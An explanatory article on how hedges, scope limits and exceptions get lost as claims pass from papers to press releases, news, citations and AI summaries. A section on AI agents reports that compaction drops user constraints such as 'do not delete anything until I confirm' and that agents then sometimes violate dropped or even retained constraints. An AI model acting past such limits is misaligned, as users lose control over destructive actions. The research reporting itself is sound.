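# Loss of hedges, qualifiers and exceptions under repeated summarization

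## What qualifiers are and how their loss is counted

A qualifier is any word or clause that limits a statement or an instruction. It may mark how sure the writer is, which people or places the text covers, what conditions apply, or which cases are excluded. Summaries, paraphrases, simplifications and reports of a text often drop its qualifiers but keep its main claim. Researchers first studied this in science journalism and now study it in text that AI systems write. These systems also carry out instructions, which can contain qualifiers too.

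Take a finding about an invented drug:

> The drug may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 60, except in those who take blood thinners.

And take an instruction that a manager might give an assistant:

> Free up disk space by deleting files in the archive folder, except the audit records, but do not delete anything until I confirm.

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug based on a summary that omits the finding's exception for patients on blood thinners. The summary reads "The drug may lower the risk of stroke in adults over 60", which covers a 70-year-old on blood thinners, and the doctor has no warning. If the summary also omits the age group, it covers a 35-year-old too. If it then omits "may", it reads "The drug lowers the risk of stroke", a claim strong enough that the doctor might replace a proven treatment with the drug.

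Losing qualifiers affects the instruction differently. Without "except the audit records", the assistant puts those records on the deletion list, and the manager may confirm it, believing they are safe. Without "in the archive folder", the list can include files from any folder. The manager can still catch both mistakes if the assistant stops and asks, but not once "do not delete anything until I confirm" is lost too. The remaining instruction, "Free up disk space by deleting files", still makes sense and gives no sign that anything is missing.

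### The kinds of qualifier

"May" is a hedge, a word that lowers the certainty of a claim. "In adults over 60" and "in the archive folder" are scope limits, which specify the people, animals, places or times a text covers. "Until I confirm" is a condition, which allows an action only after something else has happened. "Except" and "unless" introduce exceptions, cases the writer explicitly leaves out.

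Conditions are easy to mistake for hedges, but they usually limit a claim without expressing doubt about it. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, separated six things that a writer can sound sure or unsure about: a number, the extent of an effect, a probability, a condition, the author's own framing ("we suspect") and a suggestion for action. Their annotators marked fewer than a tenth of the conditions as uncertain. For example, "The drug works if taken with food" is a confident claim about a narrower set of cases, so a tool that looks for doubt will miss it.

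A claim that has lost its scope limits and numbers often becomes a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached. Peters and Bertazzoli (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which leaves open whether the claim applies to all patients, most, or some. In their study, laypeople judged such sentences more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did, so a writer can think a generic harmless while readers take it to mean far more than intended.

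A qualifier on an instruction is a constraint on how someone may do a task that doesn't change the goal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, define a "side constraint" in much the same way, with "do not delete any emails until I confirm" as their example. Removing such a constraint leaves the goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes the resulting failure in AI systems as keeping what to do while losing how far one may go.

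### Omitted, strengthened, false

A complaint about a lost caveat can mean that a qualifier is missing, that the claim is now stronger than its source, or that the claim is now false. These problems occur separately more often than one might expect.

A summary can drop the word "may" but keep the doubt, as in "early results point to a lower risk of stroke", or keep "may" but strengthen the claim, as in "the drug may prevent strokes". *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a claim that was both strengthened and weakened. A paper reported with confidence that conversations about weight between fathers and adolescents correlated with dieting and unhealthy weight control. The news version changed the fathers to parents, the adolescents to kids, and the correlation to a cause of eating disorders, but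 hedged the causal claim with "could". The claim became broader and more causal, but less certain. A single score for "exaggeration" would obscure these opposite changes, so Wührl and colleagues rated causality, certainty and generality separately.

Most of this research deliberately leaves aside whether a summary's claims are true. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, defined exaggeration as going beyond the journal paper, and said explicitly that using the paper as the baseline did not assume it was true. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, apply the same standard to AI summaries and grant that a broad conclusion is sometimes warranted. If later trials show that the invented drug protects adults of every age,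 "the drug lowers the risk of stroke" will turn out to be true, but it will still have been a poor summary of the original study, which did not support it.

Dropping an exception comes closest to making a claim false, because the shortened claim can contradict the source about certain people. A claim that has lost only a hedge or an age group might still prove right.

### Chains, and who does the restating

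A restatement is one act of summarizing, paraphrasing, simplifying or reporting. In a chain, each restatement starts from the one before it. In a strict chain, each writer sees only the previous version, so if version two omits the mention of blood thinners, the writer of version three can restore it only by guessing or using outside knowledge.

Errors don't carry over between ten separate summaries of the original, because each writer has the full source. Even if nine omit the exception, the tenth can still include it. Peters and Chin-Yee did something similar when they gave several AI models the same abstracts more than once, and they found no evidence that the rate of broad conclusions changed between tests. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a real chain in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had models rewrite their own previous output up to five times and compared every version with the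 original. Science news falls in between. A reporter may write from the press release alone, but can also open the paper and restore a caveat that the press office cut.

Much of the newer evidence concerns language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Given an article and a request for a summary, a language model writes the summary. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that it can search a mailbox or delete a file, read the result and choose the next step. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a job, and the brief it receives is often its only information about that job.

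Agents produce summarization chains without anyone planning them. When a long job exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the software replaces the earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary. This is called compaction, and it may happen again to a history that already begins with a summary. A handoff, in which one agent passes a task or its results to another as text, adds another link to the chain.

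### Counting with human coders

The most laborious method is to have people code both the source and the restatement by a fixed scheme. Sumner and colleagues did this in 2014 for 462 press releases from leading British universities, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale: no statement, an explicit denial of any relation, "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase", and "increases". A story counts as exaggerated if its claim ranks higher on the scale than the paper's.

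Each set of texts took three to four hours to code. The sequel, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* by Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), used a sheet of 191 questions and took about 700 full days of work. This labour produced high agreement between independent coders. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.88 in the 2014 study and 0.97 in the 2016 one.

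Coders can agree almost perfectly and still measure something narrower than "lost qualifiers". Sumner and colleagues took a news story's main causal claim from its title and first two sentences, so a caveat in the tenth paragraph would not change that score, and they coded caveats separately. Peters and Chin-Yee count a conclusion as broader if it turns generic, moves from past to present tense, or turns a description into advice. In one of their examples, the finding that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer becomes "is associated" in the summary, which still says that this holds in adults with obesity. Many of the broad conclusions they flagged still contained "may" or "suggests". Their percentages therefore measure how often claims were broadened rather than how often hedges were lost.

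Totals can also mislead. In the same study, 108 of 200 abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 105 of the summaries by Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The totals differ by only three, but ten summaries were broader than their abstracts and thirteen were narrower.

Agreement between coders drops sharply when they give an overall impression instead of matching phrases to a scale. Wührl and colleagues recruited online workers with degrees in the relevant field and asked them to judge the type of causal relation and which of two texts was more general. Kappas were about 0.2 for both tasks. Pei and Jurgens trained their annotators over several rounds and reached 0.67 on a similar statistic for how certain a sentence sounds. The tasks differ, but training probably explains much of the gap.

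### Counting words from a list

A computer can count hedges in thousands of texts if someone supplies a list of them. *SciZoom* (2026) follows a well-known list by the linguist Ken Hyland and counts words such as "may", "might", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts. Their frequency fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) matches whole words, so that "maybe" does not also count as "may", and skips a marker if "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it. Its list includes "probably" but not "suggest", while the *SciZoom* list includes "suggest" but not "probably".

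A hedge count is only a partial measure of certainty. Pei and Jurgens found a correlation of 0.55 between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain people judged it to be, so hedges account for about 30% of the variation. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", is plainly uncertain but contains no listed hedge. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, checked a large set of English phrases for expressing confidence and found a term from Hyland's list in 67.5% of them. The list misses the other third, though not all of those phrases express doubt, since some express high confidence.

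A word list is also close to useless for counting scope limits, such as "in adults over 60", and most exceptions, because they use ordinary words.

A falling hedge count does not prove that anyone removed a hedge. *SciZoom* compares different papers from different years, not the same claim before and after a restatement. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares hedge counts with those predicted from earlier trends. Counts were lower than predicted in statistics and quantitative biology and higher in medical preprints, with no clear change in AI papers.

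### Comparing two texts side by side

Another method is to ask people which of two texts sounds more certain, without using a word list. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs on a five-point scale, without telling them which text was the original. Agreement was poor, at about 0.25 where 1 is perfect. Large shifts are easier to judge consistently. When three of the researchers labelled pairs in which a model was used to raise or lower the certainty, their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74, but it fell to about 0.22 on pairs meant to have equal certainty.

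Lost hedges are hard to count partly because readers interpret each hedge as a range of confidence levels. Terranova and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase could express, and the average range in English was 23 percentage points wide. Two careful readers can therefore easily disagree about whether changing "may" to "could" makes a claim stronger.

Because so many human ratings would be expensive, Belem and colleagues used a language model to make the comparison. From its ratings they computed the share of rewrites whose certainty had changed, which they call certainty distortion. They ran each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory results as a tie. The model's ratings correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual, so it is a fair substitute for a typical reader but not a precise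 one. In one radiology example, fluid around the heart is "difficult to exclude" in the original, and in the rewrite it is difficult to determine whether there is fluid. The model rated the rewrite clearly more certain, while an older automatic scorer rated it less certain.

The comparison also covers only certainty. Deleting the blood-thinner exception from the running example leaves "may" in place, so a judge could reasonably call the two versions equally certain.

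### Checking a list of items

For exceptions and constraints, the better method is to list the items in advance and measure retention, the share that survives. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) generated each task brief from twelve known facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, and passed the briefs through six AI relays that each saw only the previous message. Zeng scored the messages both by searching for the original wording and by having a model answer twelve questions from the message alone.

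With a strong model in the relay, the wording search scored as much as 8.3 points lower than the other method because it counted faithful rewordings as losses. With a weak model, it scored 3 to 5 points higher in three of the five message formats, probably because the messages kept the words but lost the relations between them. For example, a message that wrongly lists the audit records among the files to delete still contains the words "audit records".

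Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEEP-Bench* that a model may answer questions correctly from memory or by a shortcut even though the summary has lost the evidence. They therefore test the shortened text directly. Their 1,364 cases with an explicit condition also contain a passage stating that the claim fails when the condition is unmet, so the condition clearly matters. A language model judges whether each item survives, and across the whole benchmark it agreed with human checkers 93% of the time. Results depend heavily on the scoring rule. One compression program kept the condition in 61.6% of cases, but kept the condition together with every other necessary fact in only 19.9%.

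All these tests require someone to list the qualifiers first, and most allow only a yes or no for whether each one survived. It is hard to say whether a constraint survived when "do not delete anything until I confirm" becomes "the user likes to review deletions", which turns an instruction into a preference.

For instructions, what finally matters is whether the agent obeys, and retention does not settle that. An agent may comply by luck with a rule it no longer has. Wang and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far compliance after compaction rises above compliance with no constraint at all, as a share of the rise when the constraint is added back after the summary:

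effective retention = (after compaction − no constraint) ÷ (constraint added back − no constraint)

If the three compliance rates were 60%, 50% and 90%, effective retention would be 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, even though the agent behaved acceptably in more than half of cases.

An agent may also break a rule that the summary kept. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracks constraints in coding sessions after compaction. Among the constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Another 24 dropped constraints never came up again, so their loss did no visible harm in those sessions.

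## From research paper to press release to news story

Much health news reaches the public in two steps. A press office at a university or journal turns a research paper into a press release for reporters, who then turn the release into stories. When a story overstates a paper's findings, people tend to blame the reporter. In their 2014 study, Sumner and colleagues checked whether this blame was deserved by comparing each story with both the release and the paper.

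### Exaggeration in releases and in news

The 462 releases came from 20 leading British research universities and covered the health-related papers they publicised in 2011. The coders looked for advice, for causal claims drawn from correlations, and for claims about people drawn from work on animals, cells or computer simulations. They graded advice on four levels: none, a hint, a recommendation to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and a direct instruction to the reader. They graded causal claims on the seven-step scale described earlier, but only for studies that observed people without assigning them a treatment. If such a study finds more of some disease among wine drinkers, wine may cause the disease, the disease may lead people to drink, or a third factor may be linked to both.

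Sumner and colleagues give examples in their supplement. One paper reported associations between antidepressants and several serious outcomes in people aged 65 and older with depression. The press release read "New antidepressants increase risks for elderly", which turned a correlation into a cause and omitted that the patients had depression. Another paper associated bisphosphonates, a class of bone drugs, with fewer repeat hip operations in patients without a previous fracture. A news story reported that the drugs "extend hip replacement life". The press release for a study of tooth development in mice described a mechanism that might explain how human embryos correct their own errors. It kept the "might" but didn't mention that the study was in mice.

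The results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Claim that went beyond the paper | Releases containing it | News, if the release contained it | News, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% (33–46) | 58% (48–68) | 17% (10–24) | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| Cause from correlation | 33% (26–40) | 81% (70–93) | 18% (9–27) | 20 (7.6–51) |
| Humans from non-human work | 36% (28–46) | 86% (77–95) | 10% (0–19) | 56 (15–211) |

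Each percentage for releases is based on only some of the 462. The advice figure covers the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or a story gave advice, the causal figure covers 182 correlational studies, and the last covers 105 non-human studies.

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. The odds that a story exaggerated the advice were 58 to 42, or about 1.4, after an exaggerated release, and 17 to 83, or about 0.2, after a release that stayed within the paper. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, which is 6.5 on the unrounded figures. Stories were only about 3.4 times as likely to exaggerate the advice after an exaggerated release (58% against 17%), though the odds ratio is easy to misread as "6.5 times as likely". Likewise, the odds ratio of 56 for human claims corresponds to a probability about nine times as high.

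Reporters did add exaggeration of their own. Sumner and colleagues took the stories that went beyond the paper and checked where the claim had become stronger. Advice had become stronger between paper and release in 78% of cases and between release and story in 30%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some claims became stronger at both steps. The corresponding figures were 90% and 25% for human claims, and 75% and 52% for causal claims. For all three types, though, the story was most often exactly as strong as its release.

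### A two-step calculation

These rates make it possible to work out how much exaggeration should reach the news. For advice, 40% of releases were exaggerated, and 58% of the stories that followed such releases were too. The other 60% of releases stayed within the paper, and 17% of their stories were exaggerated anyway:

expected share = (0.40 × 58%) + (0.60 × 17%) = 23.2% + 10.2% ≈ 33%

The raw share was higher, with exaggerated advice in 131 of 360 stories, or 36%. The main reason is that the 40% is a share of releases, and releases produced different numbers of stories, with many producing none. Exaggerated releases were slightly more likely to get any coverage, and those that did averaged 3.4 stories each, compared with 2.8 for the others. They therefore accounted for 40% of releases but 172 of the 360 stories, or 48%. Using 48% and 52% as the weights brings the sum to about 37%, close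 to the raw share.

A published rate can also differ from the raw one because of statistical adjustment. Sumner and colleagues gave each story less weight when stories from the same release resembled one another, because five stories copied from one release are not five independent pieces of evidence. The adjustment barely changed the rate for advice, but it raised the rate for human claims from 43% (49 of 115 stories) to 47%.

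If the press releases caused the difference, removing exaggerated advice from all of them would reduce the expected share of news stories with exaggerated advice from 33% to roughly 17%.

### Repeating the study

The second study by Sumner and colleagues, from 2016, covered 534 releases from journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ*, *Science* and *Nature*. These releases exaggerated less often than the universities' releases, with 23% giving stronger advice than the paper and 21% making stronger causal claims. Scientists are usually less involved in writing journal releases than university ones, so this result does not fit the common belief that scientists keep press officers from exaggerating. The link between releases and news was similar to that in the first study for causal claims, which were exaggerated in 80% of stories when the release exaggerated them and 26% when it did not (odds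 ratio 10.9, interval 3.9 to 30.1). The link was weaker for advice, at 46% against 25% (odds ratio 2.4, interval 1.3 to 4.5).

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the study with 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text. The causal result was almost identical to the original: 27% of releases exaggerated, as did 82% of stories that followed an exaggerated release and 16% of stories that followed other releases (odds ratio 23.7, interval 9.0 to 62.2). The result for human claims also held (72% against 9%), although the share of releases that made such claims had dropped from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues think a national agreement explains the drop. From 2014 most of these universities had promised to mention animal research openly in their press releases, which removed one motive for leaving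 the animals out.

The result for advice did not replicate. Exaggerated advice appeared in 49% of stories when the press release exaggerated it and in 60% when the release did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure is flawed. If a paper associates chocolate with less disease and the press officer adds a warning not to overindulge, the coding scheme counts the warning as exaggerated advice, although it makes the message more cautious. Advice is also something writers add, while the other two kinds of exaggeration usually come from removing a qualifier, such as "associated with" or "in mice".

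The two-step sum still works on the new advice figures, giving 54% against an observed share of 55%. But exaggeration in the release now makes no detectable difference to exaggeration in the news, so a sum that matches the observed share doesn't show that exaggeration passes from one text to the next. That evidence has to come from the gap between the two conditional rates, and only the causal and human claims have shown a large gap each time.

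The seven-step scale may also overcount exaggeration. It counts a change from "associated with" to "might increase", but readers don't consistently rank the second phrase as stronger, though they do rank "can cause" and "causes" higher. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) therefore counted only "can cause" and plain causal claims as overstatements. Under a similar rule, the 2011 rate of overstatement falls from 33% to 19% for university releases and from 39% to 32% for news. So a good part of the exaggeration originally counted in releases consisted of changes that readers may not notice. Overstatement in stories was still linked to overstatement in releases under the stricter rule. In the 2014 and 2015 samples, 69% of stories overstated after an overstated release, compared with 16% after a cautious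 one.

That 2020 study also compared the months before and after the first Sumner paper came out in December 2014. The share of overstated releases fell from 28% to 13%. Bratton and colleagues assumed that roughly 70% of news stories are overstated when the release is, and 15% when it isn't, so they expected overstatement in the news to fall from about 30% to 22%. It fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant. More than halving the overstatements in releases should remove only about a quarter of those in the news, because cautious releases still lead to some overstated stories. It is uncertain whether the publicity caused the improvement in releases. The 2011 rate was 19%, which suggests that 2014 may have just been a bad year.

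Researchers outside the Cardiff group, which ran all of these studies, have found similar patterns with other methods. *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026) examined 61 university releases on chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people who have suffered repeated blows to the head. It gave each causal word 0 points ("associated"), 1 ("suggests") or 2 ("causes") and averaged the points for each text. The release scored higher than the paper's abstract in 39 cases (64%) and well below it in eight. The 64% isn't comparable with the Cardiff rates, because it includes any rise in the average, however small. The average can also depend on very few words. The largest gap in the study comes from a release with one listed word and an abstract with two. Words such as "effect" and "increase" get the full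 two points even in a sentence that reports no effect.

Outside medicine, *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (Albergaria, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared papers, press releases and stories in six newspapers over almost three decades. Speculation and promises about life beyond Earth were more frequent in the releases and the news than in the papers. Its background cases show that a hedge can survive into a headline. A 2023 paper suggested, from a statistically very weak signal, that a planet's atmosphere might contain a gas that living things produce on Earth. The BBC's headline, "Tantalising sign of possible life on faraway world", kept the "possible" but did not indicate how weak the signal was.

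### Exaggeration that begins in the paper

The two Sumner studies and the replication measured exaggeration against the paper's wording, so their rates leave out any exaggeration already in the paper. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, used the trial's results as the baseline instead. They checked 70 press releases about randomized trials, a design that does support causal claims, for "spin", meaning any emphasis on the new treatment's benefit that the results did not justify. For example, an abstract might pass over a main result that was not statistically significant and highlight a subgroup of patients who did better.

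Forty-one of the trials reached the news. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 17 abstracts, in 19 releases and in 21 news items. When the abstract had spin, the release and the news story repeated it in 16 of 17 cases. When the abstract had none, only three of 24 releases introduced it, and the news stories repeated it. Only two of the 21 news items with spin were based on releases without it. The two reviewers agreed only moderately on what counted as spin (average kappa 0.56), but the pattern is strong enough that it would hold even with a good many coding errors.

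Yavchitz and colleagues also asked separate pairs of assessors whether patients should get each treatment. Those who read the full paper judged the treatment beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials, compared with 55 for those who read only the press release.

If spin usually starts in the abstract, the chain of restatements begins with the scientists' summary of their own results. In a 2020 study of observational research, Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the 168 papers in their sample already made causal claims. A press release that copied such a claim word for word would count as accurate in any comparison with the paper. Scientists may also be hedging less in the papers themselves. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (2025) cites research in which hedges became rarer in the journal *Science* over 25 years.

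Jean Brechman and colleagues studied news about cancer genetics and concluded that the main distortion occurs between press release and news story. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* (2010), itself a press release, 40 graduate students in genetics read the original papers and rated individual statements for accuracy from one to seven, without knowing where each statement came from. Statements from press releases averaged 4.78 and those from news stories 4.0.

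This conflicts less with the British results than it seems to, because which step looks worse depends on what the researchers count. Accuracy ratings also drop for plain errors and missing context, which the Cardiff coders did not count as exaggeration. The students judged each statement in isolation, so a qualifier in the next sentence could not raise its rating. The British data also show causal claims growing at both steps.

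### How often a caveat gets through

Tracking caveats tests retention more directly than measuring how much a claim is exaggerated. Caveats are separate sentences that state what a study cannot show, such as "It cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". In 2016, Sumner and colleagues pooled their university and journal samples to track caveats across 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories.

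Few press releases included caveats. Of those that gave explicit advice, 15% included a caveat about it, and of those on correlational research, 14% included one about causation. Yavchitz and colleagues found almost the same rate in their sample of trials, where ten of 70 releases mentioned the study's limitations. If the papers had caveats, most therefore disappeared before a reporter saw the text.

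When a release included a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when the release had none (odds ratio 7.6, interval 4.2 to 14). For caveats about advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5% (odds ratio 9.5, interval 2.8 to 32). Caveats in releases thus make a large difference, but slightly more than half of the stories based on those releases still left them out.

The 10% matters more than it appears to, because most releases had no caveat. Among the releases on correlational research that got into the news, 39 had a caveat and 171 did not. If each release led to about the same number of stories in both groups, then for every 18 caveats that carried over from a release (46% of 39), reporters added about 17 that the release lacked (10% of 171). This rough estimate suggests that nearly half the caveats in the news came from somewhere else, such as the paper,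 an interview or a different press release. Those caveats would have been lost in a strict chain, where each writer sees only the previous version.

Sumner and colleagues also found no association between caveats and exaggeration, in either press releases or news stories. A text with a caveat could still exaggerate its main claim, for example by stating in its first line that a food "boosts" memory and explaining near the end that nobody knows whether it does.

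### Do press releases cause the exaggeration?

The first Sumner study was itself distorted in summaries. The New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings* (2014) collected expert reactions, and its introduction wrongly stated that the study compared university releases with journal releases rather than with the papers. Edward Sykes, who chaired an association of science press officers, gave one rate as 51% instead of 58%. But he kept the most important caveat, that the research itself showed only a correlation.

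The objection is serious. Some findings may be easy to overstate, so that a press officer and a reporter would each independently change "associated with" to "causes". Exaggerated releases would then be correlated with exaggerated stories even if no reporter read the releases.

Reporters do rely on press releases, though. *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2015) traced 312 news reports about a single paper on processed meat and pancreatic cancer. Three texts appeared to account for the content of more than 85% of them: the journal's press release, a BBC story and a page from NHS Choices, a British public health website. Many of the reports were verbatim or moderately edited copies. Wording could spread from a release to the news through such copying, but coverage of one paper isn't enough to tell how much of the overall association copying explains.

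*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested the causal claim directly with a randomized trial on press releases. Nine press offices sent in drafts shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each of 312 drafts to one of four groups. The first group received suggested changes to the headline and main claim to match the evidence, with words such as "may" for observational studies and direct causal language for experiments. The second received a suggested statement about whether the study could show cause. The third received both suggestions, and the control group received only a synonym change that did not affect the meaning, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes. Coders who did not know which group each release belonged to then examined 2,257 news stories.

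The cleanest analysis, which compares the groups as randomized whether or not press offices used the suggestions, showed little effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had aimed to align the release with it and 52% when they had not, a small but statistically significant difference. The main claims matched in 62% and 60% of stories, not a detectable difference. Statements about causality appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had aimed to add one to the release and 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

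Even the headline result is odd. The rate was 52% in the control group, 49% with the wording changes alone, 52% with the added statement alone and 62% with both. If cautious wording in a release produces cautious headlines, the wording changes should have had some effect on their own.

The trial was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. Of the 144 drafts assigned to the wording changes, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim to change. The press offices rejected the changes for another 24, so the trial altered the main claims of only 35. Explicit caveats about cause had also become more common. They appeared in fewer than 10% of the offices' releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but in more than 30% of the drafts before the researchers edited them. Offices that volunteer for such a trial may already be changing their habits.

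Adams and colleagues therefore also compared stories according to what the published release actually contained. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did and in 32% when it did not. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%. A statement about causality appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not. But this comparison is no longer randomized. Press offices that accept a caveat may differ from those that refuse, and the studies they publicise may differ too, so the original objection applies again.

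The two analyses can be reconciled. In the groups where the researchers had suggested a statement about causality, 40% of published releases included one, compared with 17% in the others. If a fifth of stories repeat such a statement, the 23-point difference in releases should produce a difference of about 5 points in the news. The observed difference was 5 points, although the rates in both sets of groups were higher than this calculation gives. The same reasoning for main claims gives an expected difference of two or three points, and the trial found two. The randomized results are therefore roughly what would be expected if releases influence the news, but differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. The trial does not refute the causal explanation, but it adds little support. The best argument for that explanation is still the strong, repeated association, together with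 direct evidence of copying.

The 20% is also the least encouraging figure on retention. Four out of five stories left out the release's explicit statement about whether the study could show cause. In the 2016 study, slightly more than half left out a caveat, but it counted a broader range of statements. Most of the statements in the trial were outside quotations, and Adams and colleagues think reporters would have kept more of them if they had been in quotations.

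### Whether caution costs attention

Press officers might accept all this and still leave out caveats if they expected caution to reduce coverage. The best evidence on this comes from the trial, where releases got into the news equally often, 55% of the time, whether or not the researchers had aimed to align their claims with the evidence. Releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about causality were covered 53% of the time, against 56% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their actual content, those with such statements were covered more often, 66% against 52%. In the pooled 2016 data, releases with caveats about cause were also covered more often (63% against 47%), but those with caveats about advice were covered less often (48% against 56%). These comparisons don't show that caveats attract reporters,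 since press offices may take more care over studies they already expect to be newsworthy.

Whether exaggeration gains coverage is less settled than the Cardiff papers suggest. They report no significant advantage in any of their samples, but each sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the 2014 study, exaggerated releases got into the news more often on all three measures, by about seven percentage points each time, and in the replication they did so again, by one to 12 points. The journal releases were mixed, with less coverage for exaggerated advice and more for exaggerated causal claims. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 university releases by Schat and colleagues, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage (interval 1.02 to 2.04). *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*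 reports that papers with such language also get more public attention, but this finding concerns words like "unprecedented", which a paper can use while still stating its limits.

In an experiment described by Bratton and colleagues, Lewis Bott and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different studies by giving trainee journalists press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither difference appeared to affect which stories the trainees chose as newsworthy. They most often cited the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons.

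Readers reacted similarly. In the same research by Bott and colleagues, which Adams and colleagues summarise, caveats made readers rate the scientists as less confident but did not lower interest in the story.

Keeping a caveat only helps if people read far enough to see it. Press officers interviewed for *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* cared that a release included its caveats, but not necessarily where they appeared. Journalists, meanwhile, have repeatedly said that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. The Cardiff coders searched entire stories, so they counted a caveat in the last paragraph as retained even if few readers got that far.

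## Citations and intelligence reports that lost their caveats

Qualifiers also disappear when scientists cite papers and when officials turn secret assessments into public ones, although both have the training to understand the caveats. The scientist can usually open the cited paper, and the official has the secret assessment at hand, whereas few newspaper readers ever see the paper behind a health story.

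### From speculation to accepted fact

The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how scientific claims lose their qualifiers in *Laboratory Life* (1979), which draws on Latour's long stay in a biology laboratory in California. They sorted statements into five types, which the invented stroke drug can illustrate:

1. A speculation: "Perhaps the drug also protects against stroke."
2. A tentative claim: "There is some evidence that the drug lowers the risk of stroke."
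3. A claim tied to whoever made it: "Smith reported that the drug lowers the risk of stroke."
4. A plain statement, as in a textbook: "The drug lowers the risk of stroke."
5. A fact so familiar that specialists no longer state it. They just use the drug as the standard treatment when they test new ones.

A statement moves up the scale as writers remove the words around it. Horn (2001) explains that even a citation keeps a statement slightly lower, because it reminds readers that people were involved in establishing the fact. Moving a statement up is often justified. Most textbook facts began as tentative claims, and later experiments gave scientists good reason to drop the hedges. It becomes a problem when writers drop them without new evidence.

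### A hypothesis about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, documented this in research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg searched the English-language papers in PubMed, an index of medical research, for statements about this belief. He found 242 papers with 675 citations between them, and recorded what each paper said when it cited another.

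Part of the belief was that the protein builds up before other signs of damage appear. An early paper had proposed only that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later review cited it to support the statement, made without a hedge, that the deposits come before small cavities form in the muscle fibres. Twenty-seven papers made some version of this claim about timing, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and supported it with 37 citations. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

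The clearest chain ends in a successful grant application. One paper stated the idea as a hypothesis, and a second cited the first and called the idea likely. The application then cited both for the plain statement that the build-up "is an early event", which neither had established, and used this to justify the proposed study. Prieto, Deus and colleagues (2020) call this "hedging erosion" in *Data-driven classification of the certainty of scholarly assertions*. They point out that peer reviewers may not catch it even if they look up the citation, because the change from one paper to the next can be too slight to notice.

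Citations also left out numbers. One study of five patients found no trace of a related protein in three of them and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the belief.

Greenberg also found that researchers had largely ignored the contrary evidence. Ten papers reported original data on whether the protein and its precursors were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, or about 50 each, while the other six averaged about two.

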